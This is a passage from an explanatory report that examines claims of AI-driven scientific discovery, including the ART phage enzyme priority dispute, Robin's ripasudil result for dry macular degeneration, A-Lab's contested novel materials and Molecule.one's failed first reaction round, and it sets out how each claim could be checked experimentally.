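The team would put the enzyme gene, the partner gene and the array into bacteria that lack them, then check that the cells make each product. The array's repetitive DNA is hard for suppliers to make, and bacteria often lose some of the repeats when they copy it. The partner protein might also be toxic to the cells. After each failure, the team would have to redesign the DNA, order it again and grow new cells, which usually takes weeks.

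To test the enzyme, the team would mix it in purified form with RNA and the building blocks of DNA in a test tube, and check whether it makes DNA. A version with a damaged active site should make none. If the normal enzyme also makes none, the team would learn little, because the enzyme may need the partner protein, a particular RNA or something else from the phage. The team would then have to test the enzyme with different combinations of these.

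**Identifying the product.** Tang and colleagues isolated the DRT2 enzyme from cells and sequenced the RNA and DNA attached to it. *Recent Advances in the Molecular Mechanisms of Bacterial Anti‐Phage Defence Systems* reports that the RNA and DNA matched opposite strands of the same non-coding region, as expected if the enzyme had copied the RNA into DNA. The amount of DNA rose sharply after infection, and some strands contained up to 40 repeats. With ART, the team would have to isolate the enzyme at the right time, perhaps within minutes of infection. It would also need a sequencing method that reads long molecules whole, because short fragments of repetitive DNA are hard to reassemble.

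The team would delete or change the enzyme, the partner gene and the array one at a time, see what stops working, and put each part back to confirm the effect. In DRT2, mutations in four of the RNA's seven folded loops abolished the defence. Doing this for ART requires editing a jumbo phage, and some of these phages enclose their DNA in a protein shell that keeps out the usual editing enzymes. An array with 21 units might also keep working when one is missing.

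The team also needs to know what to measure. With DRT2, the researchers could check whether bacteria survived infection. *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase* notes that, of the reverse transcriptases that bacteria have adapted for their own use, most of those studied so far defend against viruses. But ART belongs to the virus, and it might attack rival phages, disable the host's defences or control the phage's own genes. A phage without ART could grow normally in one laboratory strain and fail in another, so the team might have to test dozens of strains before it saw any effect.

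A finding is faster to check when researchers know in advance what result would confirm it. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed small proteins to attach to particular targets, in sessions of 24 or 48 hours. Two outside companies tested 1,320 designs against 15 targets and found that 354 attached. A sixteenth target gave no clear answer because the protein clumped. Anthropic acknowledges that such laboratory tests still take weeks, even though these only had to show whether one protein attaches to another. For ART, researchers must first work out what to test for. Researchers noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987, showed in 2007 that they belong to an immune system, and edited human cells with it in 2013. Better tools should shorten that path for ART, if it leads to editing at all.

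### Who found it first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who used Claude extensively during his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work describes the same viral patterns. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that Mestre's group had studied the system for four years and had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. He asked whether those conversations could have reached the model through its training, and Anthropic denied it.

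Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and he says he can't demonstrate that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more earlier science and human direction than the words "autonomous discovery" imply. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems do "grunt work" very well when specialists direct them, and he pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Recul reports that Anthropic did not answer CNN's request for comment.

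The DRT2 papers show that two groups can make the same discovery independently. The sequences behind ART were also publicly available. But Anthropic controls the training data and the full session records, so outsiders cannot yet check its denial.

Dated drafts, analysis files, emails and conversations with Claude could show when Mestre saw the pattern. An independent expert could then compare his descriptions with the preprint. If his drafts mention the enzyme and the repeats but not the partner gene, he found much, but not all, of ART first. The expert should also check whether both groups describe the same family of phages.

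Dates could quickly rule out the separate possibility that Mestre's conversations influenced the model. If he entered the relevant analyses after Mythos 5 had finished training, training can't explain the match. If he entered them earlier, the account's privacy settings would show whether Anthropic was permitted to train on them, and an outside auditor could search the training data for his text. Anthropic could also give the same brief to a model trained before those conversations took place. If that model found the array, nobody would need a leak to explain the discovery. If it didn't, that wouldn't establish a leak, because the older model might just be less capable.

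The session records provide some evidence for Anthropic's account. Yoon and colleagues write that the transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats directly in the DNA, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated sequences. So the agent likely detected the pattern in the text it was reading. But something learned in training could still have influenced the reviewing agent's decision to send it to that DNA, so an auditor should examine that decision as closely as the recognition itself.

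To judge how much people contributed, the auditor would need the full prompt, the biology material used in training, and records of any earlier trial runs and of what Anthropic's biologists already knew about these phages. If the team had run the search several times and adjusted the prompt after each attempt, the 21.5 hours would cover only the last part of a longer human effort.

A team that wants to work on ART should talk to Mestre however the dispute ends, because Mestre's four years of research may include experiments on ART's function, even failed ones. The fact that two people saw the same repeats adds little to the evidence that ART does anything.

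## Robin and ripasudil: testing a proposed eye drug in cells

Robin is an AI research system from FutureHouse. Given the name of a disease, it chooses a biological process to act on, a laboratory test of that process and a list of drugs to try. People run the test, and Robin analyses the data and suggests what to try next. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in their preprint *Robin* that the system found and validated a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, ripasudil, which Japan approved for glaucoma in 2014 (Okumura, Nakao and colleagues, 2017, *Rho Kinase in Eye Disease*). "Validated" here means that cells in a dish took up more particles when the drug was present.

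Macular degeneration damages the centre of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In the wet form, leaky new blood vessels grow there. In the dry form, a layer of support cells called the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE) wastes away, and the light-sensing cells that depend on it die. Some press reports confuse the disease with dry eye, an unrelated problem with tears.

Light-sensing cells shed their worn tips every day, and RPE cells engulf and digest the fragments in a process called phagocytosis. *Acute RhoA/Rho Kinase Inhibition Is Sufficient to Restore Phagocytic Capacity* (Mao and Finnemann, 2021) describes this clearance as essential for vision. The process works poorly in people with macular degeneration, so Robin proposed looking for drugs that increase it.

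### What Robin did and what people did

Robin combines two agents that search the literature, Crow and Falcon, with one that analyses data, Finch. In this project the work went as follows:

1. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten disease mechanisms, each with a cell test. A language model compared the proposals in pairs and ranked phagocytosis in RPE cells first.
2. Robin reviewed about 400 papers on phagocytosis and treatments, then listed 30 existing drugs. The language model ranked them by judging 300 of the 435 possible pairs.
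3. People tested drugs from the top of the list, and Finch analysed the results. The best new candidate was Y-27632, a research compound.
4. Robin recommended a follow-up experiment on Y-27632 and proposed more drugs.
5. People tested ten of these, and ripasudil did best.

FutureHouse based the judge's instructions on comparisons that human experts had made. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, whereas two random lists of ten drawn from 30 would share about 3.3. The judge therefore ranks drugs much as these experts would, but this doesn't show that the drugs it ranks highest work better. To find out, somebody would have to run the same test on drugs from the bottom of the list.

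Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) write in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that Robin chose all the experiments and analyzed all the data autonomously. In their preprint, Ghareeb and colleagues describe a larger role for people. Robin suggested feeding the cells fluorescent fragments of light-sensing cells, but the team used beads because they were available. People also took the doses from earlier papers and prepared the raw sequencing data. For the bead test, they told Finch how to exclude debris and dead cells, when to correct for differences between plates, and which statistical test to consider. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Finch relies heavily on such expert guidance.

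The claimed time saving applies only to "cognitive labour", which Robin reduces from 872–937 hours per cycle to less than two, according to the published estimate quoted in Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026). Most of the estimated manual time is spent reading. ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) reports that Robin analysed 551 papers in about 30 minutes, compared with an estimated 540 hours by hand.

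That allows 59 minutes for every paper. A specialist would already know many of them and would discard others after reading the abstract, so the true saving is probably smaller. The estimate also leaves out the laboratory work. Rodriques and colleagues say the whole project, from the idea of Robin to the submitted paper, took two and a half months.

### The cell experiments

The team used ARPE-19 cells, a standard laboratory line of human RPE cells. They grew the cells into a continuous layer, waited seven days, and added each drug for an hour. Then they added beads that glow in the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has taken in. Three hours later they measured how brightly each cell glowed with a flow cytometer, a machine that passes cells one at a time through laser beams. Control cells received only DMSO, the solvent that carried the drugs.

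| Experiment | Comparison | Repeats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-27632 at 20 µM, bead uptake | Solvent only | Not stated in the preprint's text | Nearly 2-fold |
| Y-27632, RNA sequencing | Untreated cells | 6 samples in two groups | ABCA1 gene up 3-fold |
| Ripasudil at 100 µM, bead uptake | Solvent only | Not stated in the preprint's text | 1.75-fold (human analysis) |

The figure for Y-27632 comes from *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an account of the published version. The preprint's graphs have error bars, but its text gives no confidence interval for either drug's effect on uptake.

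Ripasudil and Y-27632 both block ROCK enzymes, which help control a cell's internal skeleton. A cell has to rearrange that skeleton to wrap itself around a particle, so the result is plausible. Ripasudil outperformed Y-27632, but it was used at five times the concentration. Ghareeb and colleagues say a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

The number of drugs the team tested is unclear. The preprint describes five treatments in the first round and ten in the second, but its table of doses lists 20. Rodriques and colleagues say the first round had ten, which would explain the difference. If 20 useless treatments each have a one-in-twenty chance of looking effective, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. The team's instructions recommended Dunnett's test, which corrects for comparing several drugs with one control, but the correction is too weak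 if the analysis leaves out some of the drugs.

### Why one analysis found a 7.5-fold effect

In the preprint, Finch calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. The human figure appears in brackets after Finch's, with no explanation of the gap. In the published version, Finch's figure is 1.89-fold, close to the human one.

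A few extreme measurements can badly distort an average. Suppose the control cells have an average brightness of 100 and the treated cells 175. If about 6 per cent of the treated measurements came from clumps with a brightness of 10,000, the treated average would rise to 750, and a 1.75-fold effect would look like a 7.5-fold one. Ghareeb and colleagues say that all of Finch's runs are available on FutureHouse's platform, so an outsider may be able to check whether this happened. Background light is a less likely cause, because the human analyst removed it and found there was very little of it.

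A checker would open Finch's notebook and compare the measurements Finch kept with those the human kept. She would look at the full spread of brightness, recalculate the effect using the median, which a few clumps barely affect, and check the control wells on each plate. Both analyses found an increase, so their disagreement over its size doesn't overturn the basic result. But a team choosing drugs to develop would treat a 7.5-fold effect very differently from a 1.75-fold one.

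### The ABCA1 clue

Robin's follow-up experiment used RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is. In cells given Y-27632, the gene ABCA1 was three times as active as in the comparison cells, with an adjusted p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁸³. ABCA1 carries the instructions for a pump that moves cholesterol and other fats out of the cell. *Impaired ABCA1/ABCG1-mediated lipid efflux in the mouse retinal pigment epithelium* (Storti, Klee and colleagues, 2019) showed that losing this kind of pumping makes the retina degenerate.

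The tiny p-value makes chance variation among these six samples a poor explanation, but it doesn't show that cells from other people would respond the same way. The comparison cells were untreated according to the methods section, but they received DMSO according to the caption to the human analysis. If only the treated cells received DMSO, the solvent could have caused part of the difference.

Even a real rise in ABCA1 could be a side effect of blocking ROCK that doesn't affect phagocytosis. A team could measure ABCA1 with and without the drug in cells that had no beads. They could then silence the gene and see whether the drug still increased uptake. Researchers had already linked ABCA1 to the disease when Ghareeb and colleagues called it a possible novel target. *Regulation of ABCA1 by AMD-Associated Genetic Variants and Hypoxia in iPSC-RPE*, for example, examines the gene in RPE cells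 grown from human stem cells.

### What changed before publication

Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2026) published the study in *Nature* a year after the preprint, as *A Multi-agent System for Automating Scientific Discovery*. The published version has the lower figure for ripasudil and new experiments. In *Robin*, a note on Edison Scientific's website, Ghareeb (2026) says the team confirmed findings in primary human RPE stem cells, which come from donated tissue. This is the most useful addition because the evidence for the effect no longer comes from only one cell line, but Ghareeb doesn't say how large the effect was in the new cells.

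In *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, Thakur (2026) reports that the team also sequenced RNA from cells treated with ripasudil and again found higher ABCA1 activity. The rise is therefore unlikely to be specific to Y-27632. However, both drugs block the same enzymes, and the result doesn't show that ABCA1 increases phagocytosis.

The published version also presents KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the cell's daily clock and has never been given to people. The preprint's table of doses already included KL001, but the text doesn't mention it as a success.

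The reviewers may have required these changes, or the authors may have made them on their own. Only the review reports and the authors' replies could show who asked for the donor cells or questioned the 7.5-fold figure. The published paper also has four new authors, including Silvia Finnemann, whose 2021 study with Mao had already shown that blocking ROCK can restore phagocytosis in RPE cells.

### Whether the idea was new

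Mao and Finnemann worked with RPE cells that lacked MerTK, a receptor the cells normally need to engulf fragments. Other researchers had connected ROCK with macular degeneration too:

- *Rho-Kinase/ROCK as a Potential Drug Target for Vitreoretinal Diseases*, a 2017 review, has a section on ROCK as a target for the disease, mostly in its wet form.
- *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway* reports tests of ripasudil itself on RPE cells in 2020.
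- *Thrombospondin 1 Mediates Autophagy Upon Inhibition of the Rho-Associated Protein Kinase Inhibitor* names ROCK as a potential target for macular degeneration. In that study, which appeared six months before Robin's preprint, another ROCK inhibitor made ARPE-19 cells recycle more of their own components.

In *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Tran quotes Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, as saying that "anyone in the field would have known" this was a meaningful hypothesis. The FutureHouse team conceded that the idea wasn't a bold leap, but replied that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form, and that they would have struggled to come up with the idea without their agents.

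Robin may well have been first to propose ripasudil for dry macular degeneration because of its effect on phagocytosis. The broader claim about all ROCK inhibitors is harder to defend, because the thrombospondin study proposed ROCK as a target based on work in RPE cells, and its abstract doesn't limit the proposal to the wet form. Ghareeb and colleagues also found that Robin's literature search had included a paper showing that Y-27632 improves phagocytosis in human RPE cells that do it poorly.

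Robin's suggestions for other diseases are another reason to be cautious about novelty. Robin was supposed to propose compounds that nobody had tested against the disease, yet its glaucoma list includes ripasudil, an approved glaucoma drug. ROCK inhibitors also appear in its lists for lung scarring and for Charcot-Marie-Tooth disease, a nerve disorder. When a system proposes the same class of drug for many diseases, each proposal is weaker evidence.

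A weak claim to novelty matters for a patent, but it doesn't make ripasudil a worse treatment. Other groups had already found that ROCK inhibitors affect how RPE cells handle waste, which makes the cell result more believable.

### How to design a first confirming experiment

A team that wants to rely on the ripasudil result should repeat the experiment in a way that could prove it wrong. Before starting, they would write down one main prediction, such as "RPE cells take up more fragments of light-sensing cells with 10 µM ripasudil than with solvent alone". They would also choose how to measure brightness, which cells to exclude and the smallest effect worth pursuing. If the drug then worked only at 100 µM, it would have failed the test.

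**Controls.** The experiment needs conditions in which the team already knows what should happen:

| Condition | Expected result | Meaning of a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent only, with beads | Normal uptake | The solvent or the handling affects the cells |
| MFGE8, a protein that promotes phagocytosis | Higher uptake | The test can't detect an increase |
| Chilled cells, with beads | Very little glow | The glow isn't a measure of engulfing |
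| Ripasudil, no beads | Very little glow | The drug itself makes cells brighter |

Ghareeb and colleagues used MFGE8 as a positive control, although it was also one of Robin's first five candidates. Without a working positive control, a negative result for ripasudil could have come from a faulty test rather than an ineffective drug.

The team should also check the cell counts. Each well received the same amount of beads, so if a drug killed or dislodged 40 per cent of the cells, each remaining cell would have 1.67 times as many beads available to it. That could produce nearly the whole 1.75-fold effect without any improvement in phagocytosis. The team ran each well through the cytometer until it was empty, so they could get the ripasudil cell counts from the existing data.

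Ghareeb and colleagues tested each drug at only one concentration, choosing the highest when earlier papers gave several. A confirming experiment might test ripasudil at 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 µM. If the drug works by blocking ROCK, uptake should begin to rise at the doses that block the enzyme and then level off. If uptake rises only at 100 µM, far above the dose that fully blocks ROCK, the drug is probably acting on something else.

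The preprint gives the concentration of siponimod, one of the drugs that failed, as 10 mM. That is ten thousand times the concentration of fingolimod, which acts on the same family of receptors. It is probably a misprint for 10 µM. If it isn't, the experiment doesn't show whether siponimod works at a sensible dose.

**Repeats.** The team recorded at least 4,000 measurements per well, which they say gave adequate statistical power. But cells from one well share the same drug solution, handling and origin, so they don't count as independent repeats. Several wells from one batch are technical repeats, which show how precisely the team can measure that batch. Biological repeats use cells from different donors, or at least cultures grown and treated on separate occasions, and show whether the effect appears again.

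The width of the confidence interval depends heavily on the number of donors. Suppose ripasudil increases uptake 1.75-fold on average, and the effect varies between donors with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the natural log scale, or roughly a third. A typical experiment with three donors would give a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.8-fold to 3.7-fold, which includes no effect. With six donors, the interval would run from about 1.3-fold to 2.4-fold. Measuring a million more cells from the same three people would hardly narrow the first interval.

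**Blinding.** The preprint's text doesn't mention blinding. One person should prepare the drugs under code numbers and place them in random positions on the plate, because wells at the edge dry out faster. Another, who doesn't know which wells contain ripasudil, should run the test and set the rules for separating live cells from debris. Competent analysts can set different rules, and someone who hopes the drug works may favour those that make it look better.

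As with the Kosmos claims, somebody should redo the analysis from the raw files without seeing the system's answer. In Robin's case, a human analysis showed that the 7.5-fold figure needed investigation.

Each repeat takes more than a week because the cells need time to form a layer and mature. Donor cells take longer to obtain and may grow poorly. Even so, the experiment is small compared with an animal test.

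### From a dish to an eye

The bead test captures only part of what RPE cells do in the eye. According to the preprint's methods, the beads were *E. coli* beads, so the cells were responding to bacterial material rather than the fragments they normally clear, and they may use different receptors for the two. The test also ended after three hours and measured how much the cells swallowed, not whether they finished digesting it. If a diseased cell already has trouble breaking down its waste, making it swallow more could do harm.

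A closer test would use fragments of light-sensing cells, as Robin originally suggested, and RPE cells with a relevant defect. Piskova (2026) describes one such model, in which RPE cells grown from human stem cells become sparse, stretched and worse at engulfing the fragments. But cells in a dish can't reproduce decades of ageing, and poor phagocytosis may be a result of the disease rather than its cause. In advanced dry macular degeneration, many RPE cells have died, and a drug can't improve phagocytosis in dead cells.

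The drug must also reach the RPE at a useful concentration. Optician's *What is ROCK?* describes ripasudil as a 0.4 per cent eye drop used twice a day. A drop of about 40 microlitres contains 0.16 mg of the drug. If all of it spread evenly through the roughly 4 millilitres of gel inside the eye, the concentration would be about 120 µM, slightly more than the 100 µM in the dish. But most of a drop drains away or stays near the front of the eye, so the RPE would receive far less. Ripasudil may work at lower doses, which is another reason to test them. If it doesn't, doctors might have to inject it.

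Ghareeb and colleagues cite ripasudil's established safety as an advantage, but that record comes from patients who used it as an eye drop for glaucoma. Injections, or years of higher doses at the back of the eye, would need their own safety tests. In *Transient rho-associated coiled-coil containing kinase (ROCK) inhibition on human retinal pigment epithelium*, Kitahata, Ichikawa and colleagues (2020) warn that ROCK inhibitors may widen small arteries in the human retina. They also found that activity in the ROCK pathway stayed lower for some time after RPE cells were briefly treated. That might allow less frequent doses, but it could also make side effects last longer.

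An animal study could answer some of these questions. Animals without MerTK would be a reasonable first choice, because their RPE cells can't clear fragments properly and Mao and Finnemann have shown that blocking ROCK helps such cells. Researchers could measure how much ripasudil reaches the RPE and check whether the RPE cells clear more fragments and the light-sensing cells survive longer. But mice and rats have no macula, so success would show that the drug improves phagocytosis in a living eye, not that it treats the human disease.

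Ghareeb does not mention a test in animals or patients in the note, and neither do Rodriques and colleagues in the update they posted when the paper appeared in May 2026. According to a press release from Nature Asia, the authors say the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. A team checking the trial registries should also search for the drug's code name, K-115, and for "geographic atrophy", the advanced dry form of the disease. The disease usually takes years to destroy sight, so even a trial that began the day the paper was published could not yet have shown whether ripasudil slows it.

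## A-Lab and Maria: experiments run by robots and rechecked by chemists

In the Robin project, people did the bench work. At A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, and at the Polish company Molecule.one, robots mix the ingredients and software interprets the measurements. Robots can run an experiment exactly as planned without answering the question it was designed to answer. A-Lab produced dozens of powders, but its measurements couldn't establish that they were new materials. Molecule.one ran 384 reactions, but they barely tested the idea behind them.

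### How A-Lab identified its products

A-Lab makes inorganic solids, such as oxides and phosphates, by mixing powders and heating them for four hours. In 2023 its developers gave it 58 target compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly so. Their paper, originally titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that A-Lab had made 41 "novel compounds" in 17 days.

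A-Lab identified these compounds by X-ray diffraction. The atoms in a crystal form repeating layers. Layers a distance *d* apart strongly reflect X-rays of wavelength λ only at an angle θ for which λ = 2*d* sin θ. Each crystal structure therefore produces its own pattern of peaks in reflected intensity, which a chemist can compare with the patterns of known substances. The comparison is harder when the sample is a mixture, because the patterns overlap, and when different structures share many peaks.

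Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, the paper's present title, explain how the software did this:

1. It simulated the target's pattern from the calculated structure, since it had no measured one. It also simulated patterns for known compounds that share elements with the target. For each substance it made 200 variants with faults that real samples have, such as strain or impurities.
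2. It trained a neural network on these patterns and used it to name the substances in the sample. It ran 100 versions of the network, each with half the connections randomly switched off, and took the most common answer.
3. It calculated the full pattern of the proposed mixture and adjusted it to match the measurement, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. Chemists usually guide this by hand. At A-Lab, a program trained by trial and error chose what to adjust, such as the spacing of the atoms or the share of each substance.
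4. If the target made up more than half of the sample, A-Lab stopped. Otherwise it tried another recipe.

The network can only identify structures in its training set, so it will mislabel any other substance as a similar one. The refinement may not expose the mistake, because it minimizes the difference between two curves and, with enough adjustable parameters, can produce a passable fit from the wrong structure.

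### New compounds or known mixtures

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the results on X soon after the paper appeared. He and others then examined 43 products, presumably the 41 plus two that A-Lab's developers had finished by hand. Their re-analysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman and colleagues, 2024), concludes that A-Lab discovered no new materials. The two main reasons it gives are that automated Rietveld refinement isn't yet reliable and that the predictions ignored disorder.

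In a disordered crystal, different elements share the same set of positions at random. Real crystals are often disordered, but the calculations behind A-Lab's targets put every atom in a fixed place because they can't represent a fraction of an atom.

Mg₃NiO₄ was one of the two targets finished by hand. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the structure of table salt, and chemists have long known that they mix in any proportion. A powder with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom could therefore be either the predicted compound, with the nickel in regular positions, or the familiar mixture, with the nickel scattered at random.

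The main peaks barely distinguish pure magnesium oxide from the mixture. With an ordinary copper X-ray source, the strongest peak lies at about 42.9 degrees for pure magnesium oxide and about 43.0 for the mixture, measured as twice the angle θ. An error of 1 per cent in a calculated spacing, which is common, would shift the peak by more than 0.4 degrees. A-Lab corrected its calculated spacings, but the refinement could still adjust them. A program with that much freedom might accept pure magnesium oxide, the mixture or the new compound based on the main peaks.

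A regular arrangement of nickel would also produce extra, weaker peaks, and a chemist would look for those. They can disappear into the noise of a quick scan, and A-Lab's scans lasted eight minutes. Some pairs of elements are even harder to tell apart. X-rays scatter from electrons, so manganese and iron, which are neighbours in the periodic table, scatter them almost equally. Neutron diffraction distinguishes such pairs much better, but it requires a reactor or an accelerator.

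The chemist Latturner, quoted in Chemistry World, makes the same criticism of A-Lab. She says the AI treated a different composition as a new compound because it didn't recognise that one element can substitute for another. Until software can handle this, she says, a knowledgeable person has to analyse the data and compare the result with the literature.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project with Yan Zeng, replied to Palgrave on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he supplied more data that he said confirmed the syntheses.

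In 2026 *Nature* published an *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues. They write that they meant "novel" to describe materials new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. They reclassified four others as inconclusive because known substances could explain the same peaks. The paper now reports 36 successes among 57 targets.

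To reach that number, the developers refined the patterns again by hand. They checked whether any known substance other than the target could explain the peaks and, if so, which fitted better. This is a stricter test than checking only whether the target fits. Reviewers assessed the new analysis after publication, which adds some assurance, although the developers had a stake in the answer. The refined patterns are public, so another group can repeat the work.

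The correction doesn't fully answer Leeman and colleagues, because the two groups count differently. A-Lab's developers count a disordered version of a target as a success if it keeps the same crystal structure and overall composition. Leeman and colleagues count such a powder as a known material, and both groups can be right about the same sample. The figure "36 of 57" is a respectable result for a robot, but it measures how often A-Lab makes what it sets out to make, not how many of those materials were new.

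The developers tried to exclude known materials by removing compositions that appeared in a handbook or in a collection of recipes extracted from more than 24,000 papers. But a search for Mg₃NiO₄ can miss a paper that uses the formula Mg₀.₇₅Ni₀.₂₅O for the same proportions. Szymanski and colleagues now acknowledge earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

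A summary line above the corrected A-Lab paper in PubMed Central still credits the lab with 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. Dairaghi (2026) is more careful, writing in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* that some of the compounds "may be new to science". A team that finds A-Lab cited as proof of robotic discovery should read the correction first.

### Maria's first 384 reactions

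Molecule.one's chemistry system, Maria, plans reactions and runs them in an automated laboratory, in volumes of a few microlitres. On 2 October 2026 the company paired it with Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* lists the resulting preprint, *Near Autonomous Discovery of One-pot Carbon–Carbon Bond Formation*, and says the project took 31 days.

The aim was to join two common building blocks of drugs, an amine and an aldehyde, by a bond between carbon atoms. The two combine fairly easily, but with a nitrogen atom between them. If a chemist can then remove the nitrogen, the carbon atoms can be joined directly. Gemini and Maria proposed doing everything in one vessel, which avoids having to purify the product halfway through.

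Сизов (2026), in *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*, a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 October | People ask for new ideas and suggest looking at new reagents and one-vessel methods |
| About 5 October | Gemini and Maria have an idea and a detailed plan |
| 12 October | Maria works out 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and chemists adjust them |
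| 14 October | The robots run the experiments |
| 20 October | Maria's analysis of the results is complete |
| 1 November | Final results show that the reaction works on a wide range of starting materials |

TechCrunch reports that the system chose to remove a nitrogen atom after receiving general advice, but РБК-Україна's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку*, which cites Molecule.one, says that researchers set that task. The prompts would show which account is correct.

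The first round produced promising intermediates, but the nitrogen did not move. Chemists ran further tests on the products and found that this was because two ingredients used in nearly all 384 experiments were incompatible. Neither the software nor the chemists who adjusted the plan had detected the problem.

Gemini and Maria also misinterpreted papers they cited. РБК-Україна describes these errors as invented facts. Neither account connects them with the incompatible ingredients, but such errors can easily spoil a plan. Suppose a paper shows that a reagent works in a certain solvent, and the system adds that it also tolerates acid. The plan will look well supported until someone reads the paper. Before ordering chemicals, a chemist should check the cited passages, as with a Kosmos report, and find out whether anyone has used the ingredients together, because accurate papers on each ingredient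 may not show whether the two are compatible.

### Many runs with one flaw

More than 380 failures would be overwhelming evidence against an idea if the runs had failed independently of one another.

Suppose a team gives the idea a 50 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, each properly designed run has a 10 per cent chance of working. If it is wrong, no run works. After 50 independent failures, the chance that the idea is right falls to about half a per cent. Now add a 20 per cent risk that all the runs share a flaw that stops any of them from working:

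| Runs, all failed | Chance the idea is right, independent runs | Chance the idea is right, 20% risk of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 48% |
| 10 | 26% | 32% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 17% |
| 380 | Almost 0 | 17% |

If the runs may share a flaw, the last 330 failures add almost no evidence against the idea. Even if the idea is right, there is at least a 20 per cent chance that every run fails, however many wells the robots fill. The team can learn more only by finding out whether the flaw is there.

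A-Lab used one identification method for all its targets, so a weakness in that method could affect dozens of its successes at once.

Large experiments can reduce the problem by varying the ingredients that everything else depends on. If Maria had used every combination of two options for each incompatible ingredient, the bad pair would have appeared in only a quarter of the wells. The other 288 wells would still have tested the idea, and the pattern of failures would have pointed to that pair as the cause.

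Some of that information came by luck. One of the 384 experiments worked, and it lacked the problem ingredient. If ten of the experiments had lacked it, a success unrelated to the ingredient would have had less than a 3 per cent chance of being among those ten. A single success can also come from contamination or a misread measurement, so it needs repeating. The chemists ran several experiments of their own before they planned another automated round.

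### A pilot with a known reaction

A small pilot would probably have exposed the incompatibility before the robots filled 384 wells. Chemists already have reagents that remove a nitrogen atom from suitable molecules, so the team could have used one of those reactions as a positive control. Robin's cell test had a similar control, a protein known to promote phagocytosis.

| Pilot reaction | Likely cause if it fails |
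|---|---|
| A known nitrogen removal, exactly as published | The reagent, the robot or the measurement |
| The same reaction with the new plan's other ingredients added | Something in the mixture interferes |
| The nitrogen removal alone, on an intermediate made beforehand | The chosen reagent doesn't suit these molecules |
| The whole sequence in one vessel | If the other three work, the steps don't work together |

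With four copies of each, the pilot would need 16 wells. If the known reaction stopped working when the other ingredients were added, the chemists could leave them out one at a time to find the cause.

The control has to contain the new mixture. A known reaction run only under its published conditions would have succeeded, and it might have reassured the team even though it used neither of the incompatible ingredients. A pilot can also miss a problem that affects only some starting materials, which is one reason to run the large experiment afterwards.

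### Was the idea wrong?

A negative result counts against an idea only if the experiment could have given a positive one. In Maria's first round, the intermediates formed, so the opening step worked. But the nitrogen removal was not properly tested in most of the wells, so the right conclusion on 20 October was that the mixture had failed.

A-Lab's failures show how often this happens. Only 30 per cent of its 353 recipes produced their target, yet 63 per cent of the targets eventually formed, so one failed recipe is poor evidence that a compound can't exist. Szymanski and colleagues investigated the 17 targets that never formed:

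| Cause | Targets | Evidence against the predicted stability? |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction too slow | 11 | Little |
| Ingredient evaporated | 1 | Little |
| Sample melted and formed a glass | 1 | Little |
| Probable error in the calculated stability | 3 | Yes |
| Target predicted to be slightly unstable | 1 | None, since failure was expected |

Two of the eleven slow reactions worked once people reground the samples and heated them to higher temperatures. One of the two products was Mg₃NiO₄, so the same uncertainty about the powder's identity applies to this success. Every attempt at CaCr₂P₂O₉ failed because it used an ammonium phosphate, which breaks down and evaporates above 450 °C. Maria's incompatible pair was also a single fault that spoiled every run.

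More time in the furnace wouldn't fix the three computational failures. In one of them, every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead. The database predicts that LaMnO₃ is very unstable, although chemists have made it many times. If that calculation is wrong, the prediction that La₅Mn₅O₁₆ is stable can't be relied on either, because a compound's stability is judged against that of competing compounds.

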